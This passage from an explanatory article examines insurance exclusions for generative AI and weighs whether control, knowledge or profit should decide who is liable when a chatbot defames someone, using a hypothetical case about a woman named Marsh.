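Insurance cover for claims over AI output has become less certain. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions in January 2026. One removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, which includes libel, for claims arising from generative AI. Another also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that insurers' interest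 in AI exclusions was growing.

The exclusions probably matter more to deployers than to large developers. Standard general liability policies already exclude libel cover for businesses such as publishers and internet search providers, which must buy specialist policies or pay claims themselves. Bloomberg Government advises companies to check several kinds of policy, including media, technology and cyber insurance. It also notes that business customers are demanding indemnities, which are promises by AI companies to cover the cost of defamation claims. A small deployer may lack the bargaining power to get one.

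Standard policies also generally exclude libel that the policyholder published knowing it was false, which affects claims after a complaint. If Marsh proves that the pet insurer knew about the false claim and kept displaying it, she strengthens her case, but the company's own insurer may no longer have to pay. This matters little if the defendant is Google, but it could make a judgment against a small company harder to collect.

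Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than initially expected. This suits a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. It may not cover a single invented accusation by a chatbot that is still 95% accurate, because some errors were expected.

In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan to create a legal form called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal reports. If such a firm ran the vet-finding chatbot, Marsh would have a clear defendant. But she might win and receive nothing unless the law required the firm to hold enough capital or insurance.

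### Control, knowledge and profit

The law could assign responsibility to whoever controlled the system, whoever knew about the false claim, or whoever made money from it. These principles often point to different parties:

| Case | Who had control? | Who knew? | Who profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot distorts an accurate report about Marsh | The developer, search company and pet insurer | Nobody, until someone complains | The same three companies |
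| A chatbot accurately repeats a news site's mistake | The site over its report, the search company over the repetition | Perhaps nobody, until someone tells the site or the search company | The site and the companies behind the chatbot |
| A user tricks a chatbot into writing a smear | Mainly the user | The user | Mainly the companies, though very little |
| A hobbyist's copy of Gemma invents an accusation | The hobbyist, and Google before release | Nobody, until someone tells the hobbyist | Perhaps nobody directly |

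Control is the best guide to who should prevent or stop a false claim, because an order is useless against a party that cannot carry it out. Singapore's proposal to divide responsibility between companies follows the same principle. The principle's weakness is that a company could reduce its responsibility by giving up control, for example by releasing a model's weights instead of running the model itself. Courts could avoid this by also counting the control a developer had before release. Google, for example, would then be responsible for skipping an obvious test before releasing a model, but not for everything a hobbyist's copy generates.

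What each party knew is a better guide to blame. A company that leaves a false accusation in place after someone reports it has behaved worse than one that never learned of it, and a user who asks an AI to write a smear has behaved worse than either. But if liability depended only on knowledge, companies would have a reason not to look for errors.

Holding those who profit responsible places liability on companies that can insure against claims or spread the cost across millions of users. If an AI service earns money from many accurate answers, it seems fair that some of that money should compensate the people it falsely accuses. But profit is a crude test of responsibility, because it would make the search company pay for a smear that a user tricked the chatbot into writing, and might leave someone falsely accused by a free model with nobody to compensate them.

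The principles differ most in how they treat the first appearance of an invented claim. Marsh lost two interviews before any company knew what the chatbot had written. If liability required knowledge, she would receive nothing from the companies. If it depended on control, she could recover from a company that had skipped a reasonable precaution, such as the pet insurer's simple instruction to link to the register. If every company had taken reasonable care, she would be compensated only under a rule that based liability on profit. The no-fault insurance that Singapore's draft mentions could provide that compensation if companies funded it and it covered people like her. A modest fixed payment would give companies less reason than unlimited damages to make chatbots refuse questions about people, but someone whose career ended would receive much less than she had lost.
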